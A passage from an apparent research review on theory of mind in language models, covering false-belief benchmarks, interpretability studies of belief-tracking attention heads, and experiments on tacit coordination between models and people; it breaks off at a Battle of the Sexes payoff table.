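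ExploreToM became known for bringing GPT-4o's score down to 9% and that of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, to 0%. These are each model's lowest scores across 18 kinds of story. GPT-4o scored 9% when people moved objects between containers and rooms, but 77% when they mainly had private conversations. Llama's scores ranged from 0% to 75%. On a random sample of belief questions about stories that a search had selected as difficult for each model, GPT-4o scored 61% and Llama 57%. Because of that selection, these scores don't measure average ability either. GPT-4o scored seven points higher on stories selected to be difficult for Llama than on those selected to be difficult for itself, which suggests that the search partly exploits one model's particular mistakes.

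Many of the errors were on questions that did not involve differences in belief. GPT-4o answered 58% of questions correctly when the answer depended on which character the question was about, but only 37% when the answer was the same for every character. Questions of the second kind only require following the events of the story, so GPT-4o was evidently losing track of what happened. This would cause errors on belief questions even if it could account for people having false beliefs.

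### How much word statistics can explain

In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave false-belief stories and matching control stories to 41 open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect. They reused the 12 stories from the earlier GPT-3 experiment, each of which has 16 versions. In one story, someone moves John's book from a box to a basket. John is present for the move in half of the versions and absent in the rest. The versions also vary the order in which the two places are mentioned, and whether the last sentence begins "John thinks the book is in the" or "John looks for the book in the".

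For each version, Trott and colleagues computed

$$\log\frac{P(\text{old place})}{P(\text{new place})}$$

from the model's probabilities for the next words. This should be positive if John missed the move and negative if he saw it. A model that always prefers the old place gets half of the versions right.

Only 14 of the 41 models responded reliably to what John knew. The models averaged 56% accuracy, barely better than guessing, and the best ones reached 74.5%. The 613 people, who each read one passage, were right 82.7% of the time. Model accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in size.

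Trott and colleagues also tested whether the models' probabilities could account for people's answers. No model's probabilities did so fully, because whether John had seen the move still helped to predict what people said after controlling for them. Both people and models also chose the old place more often after "thinks" than after "looks for", but here the size of the effect in people was near the middle of the range for models. Writers often use "thinks" for doubtful or false beliefs, so a reader could learn this association from text alone. Keeping track of what John has seen seems to require something more, or at least something that these models learned less well.

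These results don't show the best that language models can do, because Trott and colleagues left out closed frontier models, whose training is undisclosed, and measured next-word probabilities without letting the models reason first. People got about one in six of these fairly plain stories wrong, so we can't assume they would be perfect on harder, altered ones.

### Predicting a partner and responding to one

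Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, object to nearly all of these tests because they test only prediction. People who can predict what someone will do normally use the prediction when they decide how to act, so psychologists can test only the prediction. Riemer and colleagues argue that researchers cannot assume models do the same. The distinction between literal and functional theory of mind comes from this paper.

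They had models play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a program that always made the same move. If that move is rock, the player should try a few things and then play paper until the end. A win was worth 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. In separate prompts, the models also predicted the opponent's next move. The researchers measured literal theory of mind by the accuracy of these predictions, and functional theory of mind by the regret

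$$\Delta=\sum_{t=1}^{T}(r_t^*-r_t)$$

where $r_t$ is what the player earned in round $t$ and $r_t^*$ is what the best possible player would have earned. Against a constant opponent, choosing at random costs about 1 point per round.

Meta's Llama-2-70B predicted the opponent's move correctly 97% of the time but still lost 0.97 points per round, no better than picking at random. Mixtral 8x7B, another open model, predicted equally well and lost 0.54. A simple program that learned from the previous moves lost only 0.08. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this failure to act on correct predictions the "knowing-doing gap".

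The predictions came from separate prompts, so they may not have influenced the moves. Putting a prediction into the prompt cut Mixtral's loss from 0.88 to 0.64 points per round, still nearly eight times that of the simple program. This test used a question-and-answer prompt, which suited Mixtral less well. Even when the researchers told the newer Llama-3-70B what the opponent was about to play, it lost 0.24 points per round, about three times as much as the simple program.

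A small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1 showed the opposite pattern. It played well, losing just 0.07 points per round, but predicted only 64% of the opponent's moves. With partners that reacted to its previous move, it did very well in one game and much worse than the simple program in two others.

Predicting an opponent's next move and playing well may not have much to do with minds. After a long run of "rock", the most likely next word is "rock", and a model can predict this without any idea of an opponent. The simple program also plays well without any concept of belief. Riemer and colleagues accept this and define theory of mind by what a player achieves, however it does so. Their experiment is a good reason not to infer how a model will behave from its answers to questions, but it does not establish that winning is evidence of reasoning about beliefs.

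A newer game ties success more closely to what each player knows. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) had two models with different professions try to pick the same word from a list. The best choice depends on whether both players, one or neither knows the other's profession. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected match almost every time when at least one player knew. When only one knew, most of the 14 models made it just 20–30% of the time, approximately. When neither knew, Gemini also struggled unless the prompt told it to think about the other player's knowledge. Gemini had generated the scenarios, which may have helped it, but its results show that a 2026 model can act on differences in knowledge in a task very unlike the Maxi story.

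### The same answer by another route

Hu and colleagues trace much of the dispute to two meanings of "having" theory of mind. Under the first, a model has it if its answers match people's. The second also requires the model to reach those answers by the same kind of computation. A lookup table of products gives the same answers as someone who can multiply, but only for the pairs of numbers it contains. Researchers who credit models with theory of mind mostly use the first meaning, and those who deny it mostly use the second, so both can be right about the same model.

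Hu and colleagues prefer the second meaning and think altered stories are a step in the right direction. But a wrong answer is evidence about how the model handles beliefs only if nothing else caused it. Alterations tend to make stories longer and add unfamiliar details, and the wording can mislead. One story used by Shapira and colleagues introduces a false label with "Yet, confusingly", which primes a reader to expect someone to be confused. Hu and colleagues advise researchers to identify such extra demands, test separately whether the model can meet them, and measure how people do on the same items.

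A model can give the right answer without tracking what a character believes. If Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom, a model might say that Anne will look in the kitchen because that is where forks usually are. Developers can also train a model on the items it failed, which Hu and colleagues call "training away". The model then passes those items even if its way of solving them hasn't changed. Training on relevant stories can sometimes improve results on other tests too. When Sclar and colleagues trained a small Llama model on ExploreToM stories, its score on an older false-belief test rose from 68% to 95%, but its score on FANToM, which uses much longer texts, stayed below 1%.

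Ullman expected later models to pass the altered stories but argued that doubt would still be reasonable, because we judge minds partly by what we know about how they work. For example, people don't feel rude ignoring a recorded "have a nice day". The point is fair, but if a different computation might have produced the correct answers, they show neither that a model reasons about beliefs nor that it doesn't. Finding out requires examining the computation itself.

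## What goes on inside a model when it answers a false-belief question

Researchers who study a model's internal computation use open-weight models because they can record the numbers the model computes, change some of them and see how this affects the answer.

### Attention heads

A language model processes text in a series of layers. It keeps a long list of numbers for every token, and each layer adds to those numbers. Part of what a layer adds comes from attention heads, small components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head gives each earlier token a weight, then adds up information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. Qwen2.5-14B has 48 layers with 40 heads each, or 1,920 heads.

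Some attention heads develop recognisable functions during training. According to the survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), some heads link verbs to their objects, while induction heads continue repeated sequences. If "Maxi Smith" appeared earlier in a text and "Maxi" appears again, an induction head makes "Smith" more likely to come next. A model could therefore have heads that specialise in tracking other people's beliefs, but it could also pass a false-belief test without them.

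### Reading a belief from the model's activity

The simplest way to look for a belief inside a model is to train a probe, a small separate program that predicts something about the story from the model's internal numbers. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, did this with Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023. In one of their stories, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk while Noor isn't looking. The story ends with a statement, such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk". For each of the model's attention heads, they trained one probe to predict whether the statement was true and another to predict whether Noor would believe it.

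Probes on many attention heads could predict whether the statement was true. Probes on most heads could not predict Noor's view, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers did so with over 80% accuracy. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports similar results for a model that takes video as input.

Yet Mistral-7B answered only 33% of two-choice false-belief questions correctly, which is worse than guessing. The model contained the information but evidently wasn't using it to answer. A probe can detect any pattern that correlates with the belief, even if later layers don't use it.

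Zhu and colleagues then tried to change the answers by pushing the heads' outputs in the directions the probes had found. The direction for Noor's view alone made no real difference to accuracy on false-belief questions (30%), but the direction for "Noor believes it, but it is false" raised it to 66%. Accuracy on true-belief questions fell from 95% to 85%. The model still got both versions of a story right more often (58%, up from 31%), so the push did more than replace one kind of error with another.

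Steele, Wen and Han (2026) found an even clearer gap between what a probe can read and what controls the answer. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, they gave models sentences like "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, a probe at the colour word distinguished perfectly between colours that belonged to Anna's belief and colours that belonged to reality. But the part of the activity at that word that controls the answer stored only the colour. Changing it affected answers about reality almost as much as answers about Anna's belief. The model chose between belief and reality later, when it processed the question.

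### Copying activity from one story into another

Activation patching tests what information a model uses to produce its answer. Researchers run the model on two prompts, save one component's output from the first run, and substitute it for the same component's output in the second. They change nothing else and let the model finish. If the answer changes, the component carries information that affects the answer, and the new answer often indicates what that information is.

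*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) used patching to trace how Llama-3-70B answers questions about two characters. Suppose Bob fills a jar with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model answers "coffee" when asked what Carla believes the cup contains. In a second story, Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea. The researchers copied the numbers at the last token of the second prompt into the first. Copying them after layer 56 changed the answer to "tea", so the model had already fetched the word by then. Copying them between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer".

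"Beer" is not the right answer to either prompt, but it makes sense if the copied numbers meant something like "the drink that came first", which is tea in the second story but beer in the first. Prakash and colleagues call this process a lookback. The model puts a label next to a piece of information and a copy of the label where it will need the information later. Attention heads then match the two. If the story says that Carla can see what Bob does, the model forms another label that lets it use Bob's actions to answer questions about Carla.

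The researchers found the same process in Qwen2.5-14B and the much larger Llama-3.1-405B. Their account of how a model gets from a story to an answer about a belief is the most detailed so far. But the main stories require little theory of mind. Each character fills one container and nobody changes the contents afterwards, so a character may not know what a container holds but never has a false belief about it. Labels for first and second would also be just as useful for remembering which customer ordered which drink.

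### The same heads for beliefs, photographs and Python

Sahin and colleagues compared false beliefs with two other things that can go out of date. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-14B and repeated some of the analyses with Google's Gemma-2-27B.

In one belief story, Alice sees a taco truck on Elm Avenue and drives away. Bob then moves the truck to Juniper Lane, and the model has to say where Alice would look for it. In the matching photograph story, someone photographs the truck before Bob moves it, and the model has to say where the photograph shows it. The third task is a short Python program in which `b = a.copy()` makes a separate copy of the list `a`, so `b` keeps its old values when `a` changes. Each task also has a version in which nothing is out of date, because Alice watches the move, someone takes the photograph after it, or the program uses `b = a`, which only gives the same list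 a second name.

To separate noticing that a belief is out of date from finding the answer, Sahin and colleagues patched heads between three kinds of prompt pair:

| What differs | First prompt | Second prompt | Answer after a successful patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only whether the belief is out of date | Elm to Juniper, Alice misses it (Elm) | Juniper to Elm, Alice sees it (Elm) | Juniper |
| Only the answer | Elm to Juniper, Alice misses it (Elm) | Juniper to Elm, Alice misses it (Juniper) | Elm |
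| Both | Elm to Juniper, Alice misses it (Elm) | Elm to Juniper, Alice sees it (Juniper) | Elm |

In the top row, the right answer to both prompts is Elm, so copying a head that carries "Elm" should change nothing. Copying a head that carries "this belief is out of date" should instead push the model towards Juniper, the truck's old location in the second story.

They measured each push in logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. If $L$ is an answer's logit before the patch and $L^*$ its logit afterwards, a head's score is

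$$s=\big(L^*_{\text{predicted}}-L^*_{\text{original}}\big)-\big(L_{\text{predicted}}-L_{\text{original}}\big)$$

A score of 1 means that the patch multiplied the odds of the predicted answer over the original one by about 2.7.

In Qwen, the heads that responded to an out-of-date belief were mostly in layers 29–35, and those that retrieved the answer were mostly in layers 36–46. To test whether the two effects add up, Sahin and colleagues summed each head's scores from the first two kinds of pair and compared the sums with its scores from the third. Across all 1,920 heads, the correlation was 0.98, compared with 0.81 and 0.72 for the two sets of scores separately. In Gemma, the correlation for the sums was 0.99. This would be expected if mostly different heads produce the two effects and the effects interact little. The effects add only approximately, though, because in Qwen the sum fits best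 when the answer effect is scaled to about four fifths of its measured size.

They then compared the out-of-date scores across tasks. A correlation of 1 would mean that the same heads matter in the same proportions. With negative scores set to zero, the correlation was 0.90 between beliefs and Python, 0.85 between photographs and Python, and 0.76 between beliefs and photographs. Most heads do almost nothing in any task, so the correlations mainly reflect a few dozen influential heads. Still, the belief scores resemble the Python scores more than they resemble the photograph scores, even though the belief and photograph stories share settings and plots. That would be hard to explain if the heads were responding to familiar story material.

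### Using photographs to change answers about beliefs

Two tasks can involve the same heads even if those heads carry a different signal in each. Sahin and colleagues therefore took 22 heads that mattered for out-of-date beliefs and, for each task, calculated how their average output differed between out-of-date and up-to-date prompts. They scaled these differences to the same size for each task, added them to the heads' outputs on belief questions, and compared the effect with that of adding a vector in a random direction.

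The difference calculated from photographs moved the belief answers 23.2 logits towards the alternative, compared with 20.9 for the difference calculated from beliefs and 15.6 for the one calculated from Python. So the signal for an out-of-date photograph can replace the signal for an out-of-date belief. The slightly larger effect of the photograph difference doesn't mean the model handles beliefs as a kind of photograph.

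Transfer to the other tasks was weaker. The table gives each effect as a percentage of what the task's own signal achieved:

| Questions about | Belief signal | Photograph signal | Python signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100% | 111% | 75% |
| Photographs | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| Python | 36% | 39% | 100% |

The heads therefore share part of their signal across the tasks, but part also seems specific to each task. Sahin and colleagues picked the heads for their role in belief questions, which may partly explain why transfer worked best there.

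The researchers also tested whether the signal directs the retrieval heads' attention. Before any change, these heads gave 11.5% of their attention to the correct location in false-belief stories and 3.5% to the other one. When the researchers reversed the out-of-date signal just before these heads, the other location received more attention than the correct one, but the model switched its answer to that location in only 5% of stories. When they instead added the signal in true-belief stories, the model switched in 31%. Redirecting attention alone rarely changed the answer, so other information must also support it.

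Another weakness of the stories is that the false-belief answer is always the location mentioned first, so they can't be used to distinguish a response to outdated information from a response to position. Sahin and colleagues could separate the two only in Python programs. When they kept the answer's position the same, patching still had about 90% or more of its usual effect. The heads can evidently respond to something other than position, at least in programs.

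### The search for a mind-reading module

Other researchers have looked for parts of a model used only for theory of mind. In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) searched for the parameters that most affect false-belief performance, leaving out those most important for language in general. Overwriting at most 0.003% of the parameters in Llama-3-8B cut its average score on Kosinski's scenarios from 62% to 49%. Random changes had no such effect.

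These parameters affect how a model keeps track of word position. Changing them also made models worse at repeating a passage of text, and most did worse on a broad knowledge exam, so the parameters don't appear to be a small theory-of-mind module. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3-8B, accuracy rose from 88% to 96% on false-belief stories about mislabelled containers, but fell from 90% to 67% on stories in which someone had told the character what was inside. The changes seem to have made the model rely more on the label, rather than removing an ability to understand false beliefs.

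Two other studies used a method from brain imaging to find the units most active during theory-of-mind stories compared with control stories, then switched those units off and measured how much performance fell. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, tried this on 11 language models, using ten false-belief and ten false-photograph stories. Switching off the "theory of mind" units did no more damage than switching off random ones, and units selected with arithmetic problems mattered more for the theory-of-mind tests. With so few stories, the method may have picked the wrong units, so this is weak evidence that no theory-of-mind module exists.

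*On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models using 1,400 items. This time, removing the selected units did hurt theory-of-mind scores more than removing the least responsive units. It also hurt the models' understanding of non-literal language and their tracking of where objects are. Both of these wider effects fit shared machinery better than a separate theory-of-mind module.

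*Mechanist* (2026) reports "belief heads" in the small Pythia and OLMo models, and notes that removing random heads instead has little effect. This shows that the heads matter for belief questions, but showing that they matter *only* for belief questions would require controls like the photographs and Python programs.

### What a general mechanism leaves open

Sahin and colleagues' results are good evidence that models don't pass these tests only by recalling the Maxi story or its retellings. Memory of a plot doesn't explain why the same attention heads handle a copied Python list. The model might still rely on a more abstract template, since all the tasks have the same simple structure.

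The results also count against a dedicated module that handles the whole task. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) provides separate evidence. Steele, Wen and Han trained an intervention to control which of two colours a model gave as its answer. An intervention trained on one kind of context, such as a hypothetical, also worked on beliefs, paintings and statements about the past. It scored 0.71 to 0.89 in three models with about 3 billion parameters, on a scale where 0 is a random intervention and 1 is full transfer. One of these models, Qwen2.5-3B, could not reliably work out a belief from what a character had seen, so having the shared mechanism isn't enough to pass a false-belief test.

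It is still unclear how a model works out that a belief is out of date. Sahin and colleagues patched heads only at the last token of the prompt, and by then the model may already have inferred from the story that Alice missed the move. Belief-specific processing seems most likely at that earlier step, because the inference depends on what people can see and what others tell them. In Llama-3-70B, the label for who can see whom forms at the sentence about visibility, well before the question. An error in the earlier inference might also explain some failures on altered stories, such as those with transparent containers, but Sahin and colleagues did not run their experiments on such stories.

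Their evidence comes from two fairly small models released in 2024, three story templates and one Python template. The belief stories have only two possible answers, and the models answered without writing out any reasoning. Current frontier models, which often reason at length first, may work differently. Sahin and colleagues suggest adding a third location, or asking about two characters with different beliefs, to find out whether the signal points to a particular piece of information or only makes the model favour one of two options.

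Sahin and colleagues contrast their findings with brain research, in which a region near the right temple and ear, the right temporoparietal junction, responds more to false beliefs than to false photographs. The standard interpretation is that part of the human brain is dedicated to thinking about minds. But this is contested, and they cite a 2011 paper in which Alicia Callejas and others ask whether the comparison tests theory of mind or working memory. Stronger activity also doesn't show that the region works only on beliefs. These models may therefore not differ from people in relying on general-purpose parts.

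## Choosing the same option as a partner without talking

In a pure coordination game, two players win if they choose the same option and get nothing if they don't. The right answer is therefore whatever the partner chooses, whereas a false-belief question has a right answer before anyone replies. Players can match by thinking about what their partner will choose, or because they have the same habits. Two copies of one model share nearly all their habits.

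### Why game theory does not pick a match

Suppose two players each have to name one of five colours. All five matches are Nash equilibria, which means that neither player could do better by changing only their own choice. The matches all pay the same, so the payoffs give no reason to prefer red to blue. Standard game theory also assumes that the names of the options make no difference. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, prove that a player who ignores names can only choose every option with equal probability. With $n$ options, two such players match with probability

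$$n\times\frac{1}{n}\times\frac{1}{n}=\frac{1}{n}$$

or 20% of the time with five colours. Neither player can guarantee a better result, because nothing beats chance against a partner who picks at random.

Players can solve some games by reasoning alone when the options are not equally good. If one option wins whatever the partner does, for example, both players should take it. *Rational coordination with no communication or conventions* (2017) analyses which win-or-lose games players can solve through purely rational principles. Such principles can't single out one of five equally good colours. To beat chance, the players have to use the colours' names, as Schelling's acquaintances used the names of the coin's sides when they said "heads".

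### Measuring how often players match

The coordination index (CI) is the probability that two players drawn at random from a group chose the same option. If $m_j$ of $n$ players choose option $j$, then

$$CI=\sum_j\frac{m_j(m_j-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

The normalised coordination index (NCI) multiplies this by the number of options. Suppose ten players split 6, 2, 1 and 1 over four options. Then

$$CI=\frac{6\cdot5+2\cdot1+0+0}{10\cdot9}\approx0.36\qquad NCI=4\times\frac{32}{90}\approx1.42$$

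Random choice gives an NCI of about 1 regardless of the number of options, and perfect agreement gives an NCI equal to that number. These ten players scored somewhat above chance, where the maximum was 4.

The index depends on whose answers are pooled. If one model always outputs "red" and another always outputs "blue", copies of the same model match every time, but pooling an equal number of answers from both models lowers the index to about 0.5.

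### The same questions for people and models

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on multiple-choice questions that *Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2010) had given to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. There are 14 questions for each city, and each question has three versions. In "pick", participants choose an option, with no mention of a partner. In "guess", they predict what a partner will choose. In "coordinate", both players are rewarded if they choose the same option. In the last two versions, the models were told that their partner was another language model. Each model answered every question 90 times, 30 in each of three orders of the options.

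The main comparison pools seven open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families. The pooled models agreed more than people did under the "pick" instruction. Under the other two instructions, they did about as well as people in Amsterdam but clearly worse in Nottingham.

People and models differed most on three of the Nottingham questions. People who were trying to match overwhelmingly chose Saturday night from five times of the week, while the models split between two answers. People chose "win money" from five prizes and reached an NCI of 4.33 out of 5, while the models mostly chose "win chocolate" and reached 2.71. When the options were Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people favoured Florida, while the models tended to choose the first place listed.

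Taking the first option is a poor strategy here only because the order changed between runs, which the prompt didn't mention. In Schelling's vote between Jones and Robinson, everyone saw the same list, and taking the first name worked. Recent models can also reason this way. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) reproduces a response in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 chooses "Alpha" over "Beta" because Alpha comes first in the alphabet and in the description. Always taking the first option can raise the NCI even when the order changes. If a five-option list appears in three orders, each starting with a different option, a model that does this gets an NCI of about 1.6 over 90 runs without considering what anyone else would choose.

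The mixed pool also makes the models look worse in Nottingham than they do within one family. Aharon and colleagues give separate results for three Llama models and two Qwen models:

| NCI | Pick | Guess | Coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Amsterdam:** people | 1.12 | 1.27 | 1.85 |
| Llama | 2.02 | 1.79 | 2.24 |
| Qwen | 1.77 | 1.82 | 1.92 |
| **Nottingham:** people | 1.20 | 1.98 | 2.18 |
| Llama | 2.21 | 2.01 | 2.50 |
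| Qwen | 1.99 | 2.11 | 2.14 |

Llama beats people on every line, and Qwen falls short only when coordinating in Nottingham, by a very small margin. (Aharon and colleagues also write that people still outperform single families in Nottingham under "guess" and "coordinate", which doesn't fit these numbers.)

The first column is the most useful for judging theory of mind. People who simply picked an option agreed little more than they would by chance, and in Nottingham the instruction to coordinate raised their index by 0.98. The same instruction raised Llama's index by 0.29 and Qwen's by 0.15. The models therefore showed most of their agreement even when no partner was mentioned.

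### More reasoning and a hint about culture

Aharon and colleagues ran the two GPT-oss models at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Higher effort did not consistently improve results and sometimes worsened them, though more time to think might have helped if the models simply lacked insight into their partners. The larger model often wrote a long argument and then chose the first option anyway.

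Reasoning can also lead models to answers that are too clever. Many models chose 1979 from the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000 because it is the only prime number. When a prompt told GPT-oss-120B to think about Nottingham, it often chose 1978, the year Nottingham Forest won the football league. A partner would have to think of the same reason to match either choice, and 2000 is much more obvious.

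The city prompt, which the researchers call "culture", was still the only one of three hints that raised the mixed pool to the human level in Nottingham. It tells the model that it and its partner are people from the city and asks it to choose what people from there would like to do or have. With this prompt, the models nearly always chose Saturday night on the question about times of the week (NCI 4.74).

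The models scored almost as high, 4.67, when the culture prompt asked them only to pick an option, without matching a partner. The hint evidently narrowed the answers in both cases, so the improvement is weak evidence of better reasoning about partners. It also didn't help them pick Florida. A different hint, to choose the option most unlike the others, made the models converge on Ontario, the only place on the list outside the United States. Choosing Ontario would help them match one another but not a person who says Florida.

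Aharon and colleagues tested this by mixing answers from people and GPT-oss-120B. In Nottingham, the mixed group's NCI was 0.87 lower than that of people alone with the "coordinate" prompt, and 0.49 lower with the culture prompt. In Amsterdam, the culture prompt reduced the gap from 0.54 to 0.09. So models can match each other as often as people do and still coordinate poorly with people.

The same paper includes a game with conflicting interests, the Bargaining Table. Two players see discs of different values on a board and each decide who should get each disc. If they agree, the chosen player receives the disc's value, and if they disagree, both lose 20% of it. Pairs of people earned about 51 points between them over all the games, and GPT-oss paired with people's recorded choices earned about 61. A program that gave every disc to the nearer player, without considering what the other player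 wanted, earned more than either, between 66 and 76.

### How much agreement comes from shared habits

Ballestero and colleagues designed an experiment to separate habit from strategy. They asked 301 people in the United States and 16 models 12 open questions, such as naming any city or any colour, so there was no first option to choose by default. One group only had to give a valid answer, one had to match a partner, and one had to differ from a partner. Each model answered every question 50 times under each instruction.

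| How often two players gave the same answer | Just pick | Match | Differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two models, drawn from all pairs | 36% | 52% | 8% |

Copies of one model chose the same option 58% of the time when they had no reason to match, which is more often than people did when they were paid to match. The copies agreed 72% of the time when they were trying to match, but most of that agreement would have occurred anyway, so the 72% alone overstates how well they anticipate their partners' choices.

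Agreement between copies rose from 58% when picking to 72% when trying to match. This rise still needs explaining, and it probably understates the effect of asking the models to match. Only the prompts for matching and differing told them to think thoroughly. When the researchers added that instruction to the picking prompt, agreement fell to 45%.

The models' favourite answers also changed when they had to match a partner. They said "1" in 5.8% of responses when asked for any positive number, but in 78.8% when trying to match. The letter "E" went from their fifth most common choice to half of their answers. Habit can't explain the matching answers, because they differ from the models' usual favourites. The models may have worked out that 1 is the obvious choice, or they may have learned from their training text that people choose it in games like this.

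Some models did not respond sensibly to the instructions. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 agreed 89% of the time when picking but only 79% when trying to match. Gemma 3 27B hardly reacted to the instructions, with 92% agreement when picking, 92% when trying to match and 93% when told to differ.

The "differ" results weaken the case that matching is a sign of social insight. Copies still gave the same answer 27% of the time, even though they lost the reward when they matched. Their written reasoning was mostly appropriate and discussed choosing something obscure, but two copies that reason alike can arrive at the same obscure answer. They had plenty of other answers available, since copies agreed only 12% of the time when the researchers had each model write a list of up to 100 valid answers and choose one at random.

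Ballestero and colleagues also varied what they told the models about their partner. A model that reasons about its partner should take into account whether that partner is an identical copy, which shares all its habits, or a person, who doesn't. Telling the models they faced a copy raised agreement in the matching game by 1.7 percentage points. Telling them they faced a person changed it by 0.9 points, which could be chance. The models mentioned the partner's identity in their reasoning, but it made little difference to their choices. This isn't conclusive, since "1" may be the best answer for either partner. A better test would use a game where the best answer depends on what the partner knows.

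### Four words and three states of knowledge

Rocca and colleagues at Google published a word game called the Epistemic Asymmetry Schelling Task in July 2026. In one scenario, a model playing a tailor and a model playing a surgeon each see the words "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches" in random order. They win if they choose the same word. The prompts also state who knows whose profession, and whether each player is aware of what the other knows.

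| Who knows the other's profession | Expected word | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Both players | stitches | It fits both professions, while "fabric" and "scalpel" each fit one |
| Only the tailor | scalpel | Surgery is the only profession that both players know about |
| Neither player | bicycle | It has nothing to do with either profession |

In the middle row, the tailor has to see that the surgeon has no reason to choose a tailor's word, and the surgeon has to rely on the tailor to see this. In the last row, each player has to ignore their own profession because the other player doesn't know about it.

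The researchers wrote ten such scenarios with Gemini 3.1 Pro and ran each in all three states of knowledge with each of three prompts. One prompt asked only for the word, one asked for step-by-step reasoning, and one asked the model to think about what the other player knew. Each of 14 models therefore played 90 games with a copy of itself, for a total of 1,260 games.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did far better than most other models. Even when both players knew each other's profession, most models missed the expected match in over half their games. When neither player knew the other's profession, nearly all models failed unless the prompt told them to consider the other player's knowledge, and then most succeeded in only 10–30% of games.

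Each model played only ten games for each combination of knowledge state and prompt, so 20% is two games. Two of the scenarios also have almost the same wording, and both pair a tailor with a surgeon. Still, two players choosing at random would both pick the expected word in only one game in 16 on average, so the 20–30% that most models reached when only one player knew is somewhat better than guessing.

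Gemini also classified the mistakes in the models' written reasoning. When only one player knew the other's profession, the most common mistake was misjudging what the other player knew. In one example, the model playing the tailor wrote that the surgeon knew its profession, although this contradicted the prompt. When neither knew, models most often chose the word for their own profession as if it were obvious to everyone. When both knew, some made strange associations or invented goals, such as being original. In many other games, the players described each other's knowledge correctly but still failed to match.

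Asking for reasoning tended to reduce matches on unexpected words, and it reliably increased matches on expected words only in the most capable models. Weaker models wrote about the other player's mind when asked, but often contradicted the prompt.

### What a match in the word game is evidence of

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the scenarios, judged the reasoning and was the best player. Its judging doesn't affect the match scores, which depend only on the words chosen, but writing the scenarios may have given it an advantage. The expected word for a marine biologist and a maths teacher is "school", because fish swim in schools, and for a chef and a software engineer it is "server". Gemini came up with these links, so two copies of it are well placed to find them again. A model with different but reasonable associations would lose points. The researchers did not test people on the game, so it isn't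 known how often two people would choose "server".

Playing with a copy matters less here than in the open questions, because the two players have different professions and sometimes different information. If both copies habitually choose their own profession's word, they pick different words and fail.

The tailor's choice is the most informative part of the game. The surgeon's prompt mentions the tailor only when both players know each other's professions, so the surgeon could switch from "stitches" to "scalpel" just because one profession has disappeared from the text. The tailor's prompt names both professions in either case, and the main change is the statement that the surgeon doesn't know who the tailor is. A model that switches to "scalpel" in response to that statement has made a small inference from what its partner knows. Gemini did this consistently, and Rocca and colleagues trace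 most failures when only one player knows both professions to the player who knew more.

The game gives less support to the idea that there is one correct word. Any match wins, so it is rational for a player to choose whichever word they expect their partner to choose. "Bicycle" is the odd one out regardless of what either player knows. Two players who always chose the odd one out would win every game in all three conditions, but Rocca and colleagues would count the match as expected only when neither player knew the other's profession.

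The scoring can also reward a rule that ignores the partner. In six of the ten scenarios, the unrelated word comes first alphabetically. A pair that always chose the alphabetically first word would therefore make the expected match in six of the ten games where neither player knows the other's profession, far better than most models did.

Economists and philosophers disagree about how people manage to choose the same option. Bardsley and colleagues tested two explanations. In cognitive hierarchy theory, players predict which option their partner is drawn to before any reflection, and respond to that. In team reasoning, each player asks what the two of them should do and then does their part. One experiment strongly supported team reasoning, and the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory. Bardsley and Ule (2017), in *Focal points revisited*, tested a more conventional alternative to team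 reasoning, in which players respond as if their partner chose at random. The results contradicted this alternative.

Which explanation applies may depend on whether the players know the same things. *Epistemic Foundations of Salience-Based Coordination* (2021) argues that cognitive hierarchy suits players with unequal knowledge, while players with equal knowledge do better to compare the ways they could both describe the options. If so, the tailor who knows more than the surgeon has to predict the surgeon's choice, but two players with the same knowledge could reach "stitches" or "bicycle" by looking for the word that stands out.

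Schönherr (2021) argues in *Salience reasoning in coordination games* that players who rely on beliefs about what others think people will choose no longer have grounds to expect a partner to pick the option that stands out. Many philosophers think, by contrast, that players need such beliefs for a standout option to help them. If Schönherr is right, people don't need to reason about each other's beliefs to match on "heads", and a model that matches on "1" isn't skipping a step that people have to take.

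## Repeated play with one partner

Two players who repeat a coordination game together can base their choices on earlier rounds instead of relying on an option that stands out, as they must when they play only once without talking. They can also develop a habit that neither had at the start, which amounts to a convention between them.

### Taking turns

Most of this research uses a game called the Battle of the Sexes. In the usual story, a couple want to spend the evening together, but the wife prefers football and the husband prefers the ballet. The table shows the points used in most of the experiments below (hers, then his):

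| | He chooses football | He chooses ballet |
|---|---|---|
| **She chooses football** | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| **She chooses ballet** | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

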